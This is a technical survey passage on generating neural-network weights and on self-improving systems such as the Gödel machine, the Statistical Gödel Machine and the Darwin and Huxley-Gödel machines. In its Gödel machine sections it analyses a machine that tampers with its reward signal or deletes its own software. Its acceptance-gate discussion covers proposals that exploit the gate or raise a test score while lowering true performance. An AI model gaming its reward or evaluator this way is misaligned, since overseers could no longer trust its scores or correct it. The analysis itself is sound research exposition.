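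Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that reaches the lowest possible training loss generates near-exact copies of its examples, which defeats the purpose. Suppose there are two examples, the numbers 2 and 4, and the model sees the noisy value 2.8. (This ignores the scaling by √a_t.) If the noise has a typical size of 2, either example could easily have produced 2.8, and the best estimate of the clean value is 2.95. If the noise has a typical size of 0.3, the example was almost certainly 2, and the best estimate is 2.02. As the noise shrinks to nothing, every sample ends at 2 or 4, and never at a new value such as 3.

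Image generators mostly avoid copying their training examples because training stops long before they fit those examples perfectly. Marion and Wu cite studies in which the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of examples. In their own tests on 2,048 to 16,384 small images, copying also began later with larger training sets.

### What changes when the examples are checkpoints

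Checkpoints are harder to collect than photographs because each independent one requires its own training run. Even a tiny network has thousands of weights, so a collection of checkpoints usually has few examples relative to its number of dimensions.

Weights also have a symmetry that pictures lack. Suppose a network passes the two outputs of the matrix above through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then adds them up with output weights of 1 and 4. For the input (1, 2), the result is 1×0 + 4×6 = 24. Swapping the two rows of the matrix and the two output weights changes the list of weights from (2, −1, 0, 3, 1, 4) to (0, 3, 2, −1, 4, 1), but the network still computes the same answer for every input. The point halfway between these lists, (1, 1, 1, 1, 2.5, 2.5), gives 15 instead of 24 for the same input. Networks that behave identically can therefore have very different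 weights, and the weights in between can produce a worse network.

Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the numbers multiply across layers. *Weight Space Learning*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists this symmetry among the field's key challenges. Researchers can shuffle the units at random while training the generator, so that it trains on many orders. They can also reorder each network to match a reference network as closely as possible, or take all the checkpoints from one training run, where every unit keeps its place.

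### G.pt: weights for a requested loss

For *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022), Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues collected 23 million checkpoints from over 100,000 training runs. The networks were small: digit classifiers with 10 hidden units and about 8,000 weights, CIFAR-10 classifiers with two convolutional layers, and controllers for the pole-balancing task Cartpole. They recorded each checkpoint's test loss, error rate or reward.

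Their generator, G.pt, receives a network's current weights θ, its current loss ℓ and a requested loss ℓ\*, and outputs new weights. For training, they drew two checkpoints from the same run, added noise to the later one, and had G.pt reconstruct it. If θ\* stands for the later weights and θ\*_j for the same weights with noise at step j, G.pt minimizes the average squared distance between its output and the later weights:

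‖θ\* − G(θ\*_j, θ, ℓ\*, ℓ, j)‖²

G.pt learns from both good and bad checkpoints, because each one pairs a set of weights with a loss. Unlike a learned optimizer, it does not need gradients from the task, so users can request a low error rate directly. Gradient descent cannot minimize error rate this way because error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

A single G.pt update to random weights it had not seen before worked far better than a single step of Adam, which needed thousands of steps to catch up. But with enough steps, tuned hand-written optimizers overtook G.pt. When given a range of target losses, G.pt generated networks whose losses closely matched the targets. The model had to be very large to work well. Versions with fewer than 60 million weights mostly failed on new starting weights, and the largest version had 858 million. Each version handled only one task, one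 architecture and one metric.

### p-diff: two layers from one run

In *Neural Network Diffusion*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) generated only a small part of each of several standard image networks. Their method, p-diff, starts with a fully trained network. They train only its last two normalization layers for 300 more steps and save those layers after every step. In ResNet-18, these layers hold about 2,000 of roughly 11 million weights.

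An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turns each saved set of weights into a shorter code. A diffusion model learns to generate new codes, and the autoencoder's second half turns them into weights. The researchers generated 200 sets of weights, put each into the original network and reported the best accuracy on validation images. They compared this with the best accuracy among the 300 original sets and with the accuracy of a network that used the average of the original weights.

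| Network and dataset | Best original | Average of originals | Best generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-18, Flowers | 80.1% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| MLP-mini, whole network, CIFAR-10 | 41.8% | 41.8% | 42.4% |
| ConvNet-mini, whole network, CIFAR-10 | 56.0% | 55.6% | 55.8% |

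The gains are small, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet plain averaging gives most of them. Half a percentage point on CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images is 50 images. In the tests behind the last two rows, p-diff generated every weight, but a lack of processor memory limited those networks to between 24,000 and 81,000 weights.

A generator could score well just by copying, so Wang and colleagues measured how similarly two networks behave. They divided the number of images that both networks got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If one network fails on images 1 to 4 and another on images 3 to 6, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. For each generated network, they took its highest overlap with any original. Adding random noise to the originals lowered both the overlap and the accuracy, whereas p-diff's networks combined low overlap with high accuracy. The researchers concluded that p-diff was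 not memorizing, but this advantage disappeared in two of their own tests. With only 10 checkpoints, p-diff mostly memorized, and when they saved the checkpoints using a much smaller learning rate, its networks were no better than noisy copies.

### The memorization test

*Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the main criticism of p-diff, and three of its authors had earlier co-written the p-diff paper. It examined four generators: p-diff, G.pt, HyperDiffusion and Hyper-Representations. HyperDiffusion produces small networks that each encode a 3D shape, such as an aeroplane. Hyper-Representations compresses image classifiers with an autoencoder and samples new codes near those of the best classifiers.

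For each generated network, Zeng and colleagues found the closest training checkpoint by Euclidean distance between weights. For G.pt, they tried every order of the hidden units. They then compared each generated network's distance with the distance from each training checkpoint to its nearest neighbour, which shows how different a newly trained network would normally be.

| Generator | Training checkpoint to nearest other one | Generated network to nearest training checkpoint |
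|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

HyperDiffusion and Hyper-Representations produced near-copies of their training networks. Hyper-Representations' networks agreed with their nearest training network on 98.5 percent of predictions, while training networks agreed with each other on only 75.6 percent. G.pt's result is less striking, since independently trained digit classifiers already agreed on 97.9 percent. p-diff's generated networks look more novel than its training networks only because the training networks came from consecutive steps of one run. Networks trained from scratch were much farther from their nearest neighbours, at a distance of 44.1, so p-diff's output occupied a very small region of weight space.

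Zeng and colleagues then tried to match the generators with a simpler method, adding random noise to training checkpoints until the overlap in errors was about the same as for the generated networks. The noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the networks from G.pt and Hyper-Representations. For HyperDiffusion, they found no significant difference in shape quality.

Only p-diff did better than added noise, because the weights it generated clustered around averages of the checkpoints. Over 300 steps, each weight moves back and forth around a central value, and the average is closer to that value than most single checkpoints are. Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 random checkpoints, and separately drew each weight from a bell curve fitted to its 300 saved values. Both methods closely matched p-diff in accuracy and overlap. This weakens the claim that the generated weights are novel,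 but it does not make p-diff's accuracy figures wrong.

Shorter training, smaller or larger generators and added noise did little to reduce the copying without harming quality. Showing HyperDiffusion each network in just one additional random order made its shapes unrecognizable. A shortage of examples can't fully explain the copying, because an image diffusion model trained on 2,749 pictures of flowers, the number of networks HyperDiffusion had, did produce new pictures. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the weights of a collection of CIFAR-10 classifiers vary in 62 to 100 independent ways, compared with 12 to 24 for CIFAR-10 pictures, but they don't claim that this difference causes the memorization. The generators were also large enough to store their examples. HyperDiffusion has 1.4 billion weights, and the networks it learned from have 101 million in total.

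### Newer attempts to generate new networks

Supporters of weight generation now also point to its speed. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *Position* that generated weights often match fine-tuning with a small fraction of the computation, and that good networks occupy small, structured regions of weight space that a generator can learn. They say that adapter generation is advancing rapidly, but that generating complete models as large as the largest existing ones remains an open problem. This is a reasonable case for weight generation as a way to save time, but it doesn't settle whether a generator can produce networks unlike its training examples. Two later experiments test that directly.

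In *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) built permutation symmetry into the generator. It treats a network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges, and applies the same calculation to every unit in a layer. Reordering the hidden units in the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. The researchers prove that reordering the hidden units of the training networks does not affect the expected training loss, and they found the same in a test on digit classifiers.

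The generator learned from 50,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained from a different random initialization. To detect copying, the hidden units of each training network were reordered to match the generated network as closely as possible, and the cosine similarity between the two networks' weights was then measured, where 1 means the same direction. The table gives the similarity to the closest training network.

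| Source of the networks | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6% | 0.61 |
| Training networks plus noise | 74.8% | 0.995 |
| SANE, an autoencoder method | 72.9% | 0.98 |
| p-diff | 10.0% | 0.23 |
| Piven and colleagues' generator | 75.3% | 0.63 |

The generated networks resemble the training networks about as much as the training networks resemble one another, which is good evidence against copying. Their accuracy is still 4.3 points below that of ordinarily trained networks. p-diff did no better than chance, but it was designed for checkpoints from a single run, not for thousands of independent ones. DeepWeightFlow (2026), a generator that works on the weights directly, also had chance accuracy until reordering its training networks raised it to 39.6 percent.

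Another version learned from 100,000 classifiers for 20 kinds of tabular data. The classifiers it generated averaged 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 83.2 percent for those it learned from. It could also generate classifiers with layers 1.5 times as wide as those in training, and these averaged 82.4 percent. The researchers did not test it on tasks outside its training set. They describe the networks as fairly small and leave larger ones to future work.

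Whole language models are much larger. RPG (2025) generates weights in pieces and learned from checkpoints saved during the fine-tuning of pretrained models. DeepWeightFlow also generated complete text encoders the size of BERT, an early language model, after learning from 100 encoders trained for one narrow task. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026) extended DeepWeightFlow's method to general language models of the GPT-2 type, with 51, 124 and 355 million weights. They trained 100 models of each size. Models of the same size shared the first 85 percent of their training, which kept their units in the same order, and trained on different mixes of web text, books, mathematics, code and French for the last 15 percent.

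Biggs and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which examples differ, to describe each model's 355 million weights with 50 numbers. A flow-matching model generates those 50 numbers for a requested mix of text, and a fixed calculation expands them into weights. They tested the method by leaving out one mix at a time and comparing the generated model with the real one for that mix. The table shows the average percentage difference in perplexity over five kinds of text.

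| Source of the model | 51 million | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real model, same mix | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Generated model | 4.05 | 4.17 | 5.11 |
| Real model with the most similar mix | 5.75 | 5.79 | 6.01 |
| Shared model before the final 15 percent | 12.72 | 11.48 | 11.42 |
| Weighted average of five single-subject models | 14.87 | 15.45 | 22.29 |

A generator that only copied could at best tie with the real model for the most similar mix, so the results show some generalization. The advantage is small for the largest models, where the generated version was closer on only 43 of 85 mixes. When the requested mix changed, the perplexity of generated models changed only about half as much as that of real models. The analysis that found the 50 numbers used all 100 models, including those the researchers held out, so the test was not completely blind. Because the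 main directions it found are combinations of the 100 models, every generated model is a new weighted combination of those models.

### Why generators rarely beat their best example

G.pt's loss measures the distance between the weights it outputs and weights in the collection, not how well the generated network does its task. Suppose the checkpoints score between 70 and 80 percent and the generator proposes weights that would score 90 percent. If those weights are far from every checkpoint, the loss counts the distance as error, and gradient descent pushes the generator back towards the collection. A perfect generator would reproduce the whole range of scores, including the mediocre ones. Ha and colleagues' hypernetworks and VeLO don't have this limit, because they are trained to lower the loss on the task itself.

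The requested score affects which examples the generator imitates. If the training set contains many networks with a loss of 0.3, G.pt has examples to follow when asked for that loss. It has none for a loss lower than any in the training set, so the result depends on how its learned pattern extends beyond the data. Peebles and colleagues found that G.pt had limited ability to go beyond the values in its training set. In one test, requests for a loss of zero produced networks with an average loss of 0.2. For some tasks, the best results came from requesting a value slightly above or below the best one in the training set. Feeding G.pt's output back in and repeating the request usually brought only minor improvements, except when the starting weights came from a kind of random initialization absent from the training set.

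Biggs and colleagues saw a similar drop at the edge of their data. They scored how much the requested mix improved the generator's predictions, with 0 meaning no improvement. The score was about 0.70 for mixes of several kinds of text, but the median was below 0.15 for the five with only one kind. Those five lie at the corners of the range, so when one was left out, the generator had to extrapolate from the remaining examples.

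Averaging can let a generator produce a network better than the best one it was trained on, as in p-diff (77.9 percent accuracy against 77.4), but the gain is hard to repeat. The generated networks already cluster around the average, so a second generator trained on them would have less variation to average out.

An outer loop could add the missing pressure to improve by generating many networks, testing them, retraining the generator on the best ones and repeating. Progress would depend on how often the generator produced networks better than those it was trained on. With p-diff on ResNet-18, the best of the 200 generated networks was only 0.2 points above their average, so selecting the best would bring little improvement.

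Even if a loop of this kind succeeded, its gains would not compound, because a better digit classifier does not improve G.pt. Wang, Wang and Wang look forward to AI systems that routinely improve or create other AI systems. A diffusion model that generated its own successor would, like the neural quines, have more weights than it could output at once. The G.pt that Zeng and colleagues tested used 378 million weights to produce about 8,000, and HyperDiffusion used 1.4 billion to produce about 37,000.

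## The Gödel machine: self-rewriting with a proof of benefit

A Gödel machine is a program that may change any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the change will be beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own provability. The success-story algorithm keeps or undoes a self-change according to the reward that follows it, whereas a Gödel machine must prove the benefit before making a change and has no built-in way to undo it.

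A Gödel machine doesn't require a neural network, though a network's weights could be among the things it rewrites. It matters for self-improvement because it can rewrite almost everything except its hardware, and because it comes with a theorem about the quality of every change.

### Solver, searcher and axioms

The initial software, called p, has two parts that share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any useful program, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of p. Both parts are stored in ordinary memory, so the machine can rewrite its searcher as easily as its solver.

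The machine runs for T steps and has a utility function u, which states its goal as a formula. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the current content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the expected value. Steps spent searching for proofs count toward the machine's lifetime, so the utility function accounts for the time the search takes.

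A proof has to start from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. Schmidhuber puts six kinds into the initial program.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the memory | Unless the program jumps, the instruction pointer goes up by one |
| Reward | What inputs and actions are worth | Whenever two particular input bits read 11, the total reward rises by 3 |
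| Environment | How the world responds to the machine's outputs | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability theory, operations on strings of bits | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | What the memory held at the start, including p | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

The software p can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can include code that prints the whole program, as a quine does.

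The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which assemble proofs from six instructions. The first adds an axiom to the proof, the second applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, and the third deletes a theorem to free memory. The fourth marks a stretch of memory as the proposed rewrite, called switchprog. The fifth records an observation as a theorem, for example that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555, so the machine can learn the result of a computation by running it. The sixth, check, tests whether the newest theorem justifies the rewrite. No instruction can add an invalid step, so a finished proof doesn't need to be verified separately.

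The searcher gives more time to shorter techniques. If there are two possible instructions, a technique with three instructions has probability 1/8. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique whose probability p is at least 1/2ⁱ for p × 2ⁱ steps, so this technique gets 128 steps in phase 10. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in all. If a three-instruction technique needs f steps to complete a proof, the searcher finds the proof within about 32f steps.

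That factor of 32 stays the same however hard the proof is, which is why Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity. But the factor doubles with each instruction added to the proof technique, and for a technique of 100 instructions it is about 5 × 10³⁰. The machine may later replace its searcher with a much faster one, but it has to find the first rewrite with the original searcher.

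### The target theorem

The check instruction looks for one kind of statement, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

Switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, switchprog takes over and may rewrite everything except parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. If it is 0, p keeps running and searching for other rewrites. The theorem therefore states that switching at t₁ yields more expected utility than continuing to search. t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If check has not finished by t₁, the rewrite doesn't go ahead.

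Continuing to search has value because the machine might find something better. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. A proposed rewrite takes 10 steps to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then earns 2 per step. Suppose also that 100 more steps of searching would turn up a program that earns 3 per step and also takes 10 steps to install.

| Choice | Total reward |
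|---|---|
| Continue, and never find anything | 1,000 |
| Switch to a version of the rewrite that deletes the searcher | 1,980 |
| Continue, and install the better program after 100 steps | 100 + 2,670 = 2,770 |
| Switch to a version that keeps the searcher, and install the better program 100 steps later | 200 + 2,640 = 2,840 |

Deleting the searcher would almost double the machine's earnings, but the target theorem for that version is false because continuing without the rewrite is worth more, at 2,770. The version that keeps the searcher is worth making. The machine is applying the first section's test for compounding, but by proof instead of experiment. Both sides of the inequality include the effects of every later rewrite, so the levels of learning to learn don't need separate checks.

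The machine only has to prove which of these totals is larger, not calculate them. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial solver is AIXI(t,l), a very general method by Marcus Hutter that begins with an enormously long set-up phase. If the axioms state that pressing a lever repeatedly brings the highest possible reward, a short proof shows that the machine should break off the set-up and press the lever. Schmidhuber also expected it to be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

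### Why each rewrite is globally optimal

A system that accepts any improvement can get stuck, because a small gain now may block a larger one later. Schmidhuber proved that a Gödel machine avoids this problem, since it rewrites itself only when doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The proof is short. Suppose a better alternative lay ahead, so that waiting was worth at least as much as switching. The machine waits when switchbit is 0, so the right-hand side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left. The theorem would then be false, and the machine could not have proved it from reliable axioms.

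The theorem assumes that the goal can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. It guarantees real benefits only if the axioms about the outside world are also true. For example, an axiom stating that the shops close at nine contradicts none of the others, but if they close at half past eight, a machine that uses it to prove it can go later may arrive after closing.

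"Globally optimal" also has a narrow meaning here, which is that the rewrite beats whatever this searcher would have found in the time remaining. The comparison excludes far better programs that the searcher would never reach or whose benefit has no proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will happen, and it holds even if the machine searches all its life and finds no target theorem.

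### The old utility function judges the new one

A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function and even the target theorem, but only if the rewrite serves its present goal. The target theorem uses the current utility function, so the machine can't switch to a new goal just because it is easy to satisfy. Suppose its goal is to deliver parcels, and switchprog would replace this with a function that awards a billion points for every step. The change would score very highly under the new function, but if the new goal gave the machine no reason to deliver parcels, deliveries would stop and the theorem would be false. The machine could, however, replace a slow formula with a faster one that leads to the same decisions.

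This protects the formula but not its inputs. If u adds up reward signals and the axioms imply that the machine can reach the wire that carries them, tampering with the wire may well have the highest utility under the unchanged formula. Schmidhuber describes a related case in which repeating a single pleasure-giving action forever brings the most reward, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The deletion counts as an improvement under u, but it ends all further self-improvement.

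### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) worked on turning the design into a working program in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, and a second paper followed in 2012. Steunebrink described the state of the project in an interview that Muehlhauser (2013) published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

Steunebrink had by then built Sleight, a system that lets running code inspect and change its own variables and its list of unfinished tasks. It divides the computer's work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, so a desktop computer has about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program running on Sleight can easily break itself, but it can't crash the system underneath. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

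The proofs were harder. The next step was to write Sleight's rules for running code into a program running on Sleight, so that a theorem prover could reason about them. Ordinary theorem provers are designed to reason about things that do not change, but a Gödel machine's prover is part of the program it reasons about, and that program changes while the prover works.

In October 2013 the implementation was still in progress, and no Gödel machine has run at scale since. Steunebrink doubted that anyone would write such a program, start it and just wait for results. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small starting program, and thought people might have to test and correct such systems as they grow, as they do with children.

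### Missing axioms and trained networks

Even a very fast searcher needs axioms that describe the world usefully. People can write these axioms for a simple world like the one with the lever, but nobody knows how to write them for the inputs that a language model or a household robot receives.

The small matrix from the first section shows why such a proof is hard for neural networks. Proving that the gradient descent step cut the loss on the input (1, 2) takes only arithmetic, which the hardware axioms cover. But the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, and the same step worsened the answer for the input (1, 0). Whether the change helps overall depends on which inputs will arrive, so the proof needs an axiom about them. For a large model, the proof would also have to cover billions of weights whose individual roles nobody can state.

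Schmidhuber suggests some very general axioms about the environment, such as that the world follows an unknown but computable probability distribution. These are more likely to be true than specific axioms, but they imply less, so it is harder to prove from them that a particular change of weights will help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that formal proof is compatible with uncertain environments, since a proof can be about probabilities, but that people can't obtain the environment model or the proof for complex learning systems.

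### The Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms, a Gödel machine has trouble approving changes to its own proof searcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Suppose that the machine has axioms A and considers a successor with the same axioms and a slightly faster searcher. The successor will make any further rewrites it proves to be good. The natural way to show that the successor will do well is to argue that these rewrites will be good because the successor will have proved it. For each possible rewrite, this argument needs the statement "if A proves that this rewrite is good, then it is good".

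Löb's theorem shows that A can prove such a statement only for rewrites it can already prove to be good. Let φ be any claim, and suppose that A proves "if A proves φ, then φ". Consider a sentence L that means "if A proves L, then φ". If A proves L, it can also prove that it proves L, and the two together give a proof of φ. By the first supposition, φ then holds. This shows that if A proves L, then φ, which is what L states. A can carry out this argument itself, so it proves L and therefore φ.

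The machine can thus guarantee in advance only conclusions it can already prove, whereas a successor is useful because it will act on proofs that have not yet been found. This casts doubt on the claim that doubling the searcher's speed is easy to justify. A faster search is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the obvious proof of that. Changes that don't depend on later proofs avoid the problem. In the lever example, the machine can calculate the reward from pressing the lever without relying on any future searcher.

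One way around this is to give each successor weaker axioms. A system A₃ can include the axiom that everything A₂ proves is true, and A₂ can include the same axiom about A₁. A machine that starts with A₁₀₀ can approve 99 successors, but each one can prove less than its predecessor, and the last can't approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered leaving the number of remaining levels as an unknown in the proofs. Every generation can then use the same axioms, but each can trust its successor's conclusions only for one level fewer than its own.

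Others have replaced certainty with probability. A system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error, but not exactly. These are results in logic, and none has led to a working machine. Steunebrink called Löb's theorem a possible theoretical hurdle for his implementation.

### What a sound acceptance test must miss

Even if someone solved all these problems, the acceptance test would still reject some real improvements, because Schmidhuber's machine ignores any change whose benefit it can't prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026), Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. They define a gate as any program that receives an old program and a candidate replacement and always stops with a verdict. No gate can be both sound, accepting only improvements, and complete, accepting all of them.

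The proof scores a program 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0. The candidate q runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then makes the verdict wrong. If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no improvement on p. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement. A program can refer to its own code like this because of a standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which also underlies quines.

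A sound gate must therefore miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could list those as exceptions and get a gate that is both sound and complete.

A Gödel machine isn't quite a gate in this sense, since it can keep searching for a proof for as long as it runs. Even with unlimited time, it would miss infinitely many improvements. Some programs run forever without giving an answer, so replacing one with a program that outputs 1 is an improvement under the same score. To justify the replacement, the machine has to prove that the old program will never stop with the output 1. If it could prove this for all but finitely many such programs, then running each program while searching for a proof about it would eventually determine whether any given program outputs 1, which is impossible by a result in computability theory.

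This result has limited practical force. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a gate, it nearly restates Rice's theorem, a classical result. They designed their candidate only to defeat the gate. Schmidhuber had answered the same objection earlier, arguing that a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events and can pass over improvements it can't prove. The result becomes more relevant when the system proposing changes can predict the gate's behaviour and exploit that knowledge in its proposals.

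Guarantees are possible again if the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and considers a limited number of them, because it can then try them all. But the guarantees apply only to the score from these limited runs. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true one. This is a bigger concern for systems that have replaced proof with testing, because a test score always comes from limited runs.

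### Replacing proof with an error budget

Schmidhuber argued that the limits of proof should not worry anyone, since people can't do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely test unproved changes and then adopt them. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proposed the Statistical Gödel Machine to give such testing a formal guarantee.

The system compares a candidate with the current version on fresh examples and keeps the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough. But small risks of error add up over many rounds. If a test wrongly accepts a useless change 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake after 40 useless proposals is 87 percent.

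Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total error budget δ for the whole series. One of their schedules gives the kth test an error rate of δ/(k(k+1)). With δ at 5 percent, the first three tests get 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 percent. The rates never add up to more than 5 percent, and the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed their sum, however many tests follow. A failed or interrupted test also uses up its share of the budget.

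Suppose the two versions disagree on 15 examples, and the candidate is right on 12 of them. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would be right on at least 12 with probability 0.018. It would pass as the first proposal, where the limit is 0.025, but not as the second, where the limit is 0.0083.

So there is at least a 95 percent chance that all accepted changes improve the measured score. This guarantee is much weaker than the target theorem. It assumes that the test examples represent the intended use, and it compares only the scores of two versions, not everything each would go on to do. A change that slightly raises the score but ruins the search for later changes could still be accepted. Like the Gödel machine's theorem, the guarantee does not ensure that the system will find any improvement.

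The number of test examples is the main cost. For a simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues show that the following number is enough to accept a real improvement of size μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here α is the error rate for that test. The table applies the formula to a 5 percent budget and an 80 percent chance of acceptance.

| Real improvement | First test | Hundredth test |
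|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 8,100 examples | 18,200 examples |
| 1 percentage point | 203,000 examples | 454,000 examples |

More efficient tests may need fewer examples, but here the hundredth test needs little more than twice as many as the first, whereas detecting a one-point improvement instead of a five-point one takes 25 times as many. If each round brings a smaller gain than the last, as often happens, a careful system soon spends most of its effort confirming changes.

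In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a system adjust the settings of a program for numerical integration over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted any change that looked better on eight examples, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of the runs. In another experiment, an image classifier continued training on photographs in 100 classes. The first candidate checkpoint passed the test, and the second, trained from the first, failed. This shows that the method can govern changes to weights, but two attempts are too few to show how it behaves over many rounds.

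Candidates can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, and changing any of these requires a new argument that the guarantee still holds. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can in principle rewrite its own standard of proof.

### The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the formal guarantee. Its agents consist of a frozen language model and the code around it, such as the prompts, the tools and the loop that lets the model edit files and run tests. An agent proposes a change to its own code, the system scores the result on a benchmark, and the new version joins an archive. The system uses the scores to choose parents for the next round from this archive. Because the archive keeps many versions, a change that looks unpromising at first can still lead to a better agent later.

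*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that the machine's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model. The design assumes that an agent that is better at fixing software will also be better at improving itself, because its own code is software. A rising score alone doesn't show that this assumption is true.

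The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, judges an agent partly by its descendants. It counts the problems that an agent and its descendants solved, n_s, and failed to solve, n_f. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution with mean (1 + n_s)/(2 + n_s + n_f), and the agent with the highest number produces the next version.

Suppose agent X solves 30 of 48 problems and its two children solve 20 each, while agent Y solves 27 and its children solve 32 each. X is the better agent, but the machine will usually choose Y, because Y's family has solved 91 of 144 problems (63 percent) and X's family has solved 70 (49 percent). This favours agents that produce good successors, which is necessary for improvements to compound, although a family may also do well by luck. The machine solved 56.7 percent of 60 SWE-bench problems, but it used a different language model from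 the Darwin machine, so the figure doesn't show that it performs better.

Darzi and colleagues tested the Huxley-Gödel rule on programming problems that had not been used to choose the agents. They started from a simple agent and compared the rule with a much shallower search, which made 96 changes to the original agent and its immediate children and kept the best. They averaged each result over 12 runs.

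| Language model and benchmark | Original agent | Best of 96 early changes | Huxley-Gödel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% |

The gains carry over to new problems but are modest, and the shallow search already achieves about 40 to 70 percent of each gain. If improvements compounded strongly, the longer line of descent should have done much better than the shallow search. The comparison isn't exact, because the shallow search used fewer test evaluations and chose its winner on only 16 problems, both of which would tend to understate what a shallow search can do.

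These systems also depend on a fixed outside measure. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the Darwin machine needs external benchmarks and human-designed criteria to keep making progress. They mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets the evaluators evolve with the agents, but only within limited periods, to keep the scores stable.

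Hyperagents also goes further than the Darwin machine because, according to Zhou (2026) in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, it makes the mechanisms that produce the changes editable too. In the terms of Pu and colleagues, the system can then change the procedure that revises it, as the original Gödel machine could, but using tests instead of proofs.

The Darwin machine, the Huxley-Gödel machine and Hyperagents all rewrite code and leave the language model's weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues point out that earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level instructions or raw weights, whereas a language model can propose changes in ordinary code and text. They add that changes to the surrounding code are usually faster to make and easier to undo than changes to weights.

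Better code can't supply abilities that the frozen model lacks. Zhou tested this with a three-layer system in which one frozen model plays games, rewrites the code it uses to play, and rewrites its strategy for rewriting that code. The procedure for rewriting the strategy stays fixed. Progress scores rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, and by 33.0 points on the survival game Crafter. Rewriting the code brought no improvement on NetHack, a much harder dungeon game that was beyond the model's ability from the start.

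## Language models that write their own training data and then train on it

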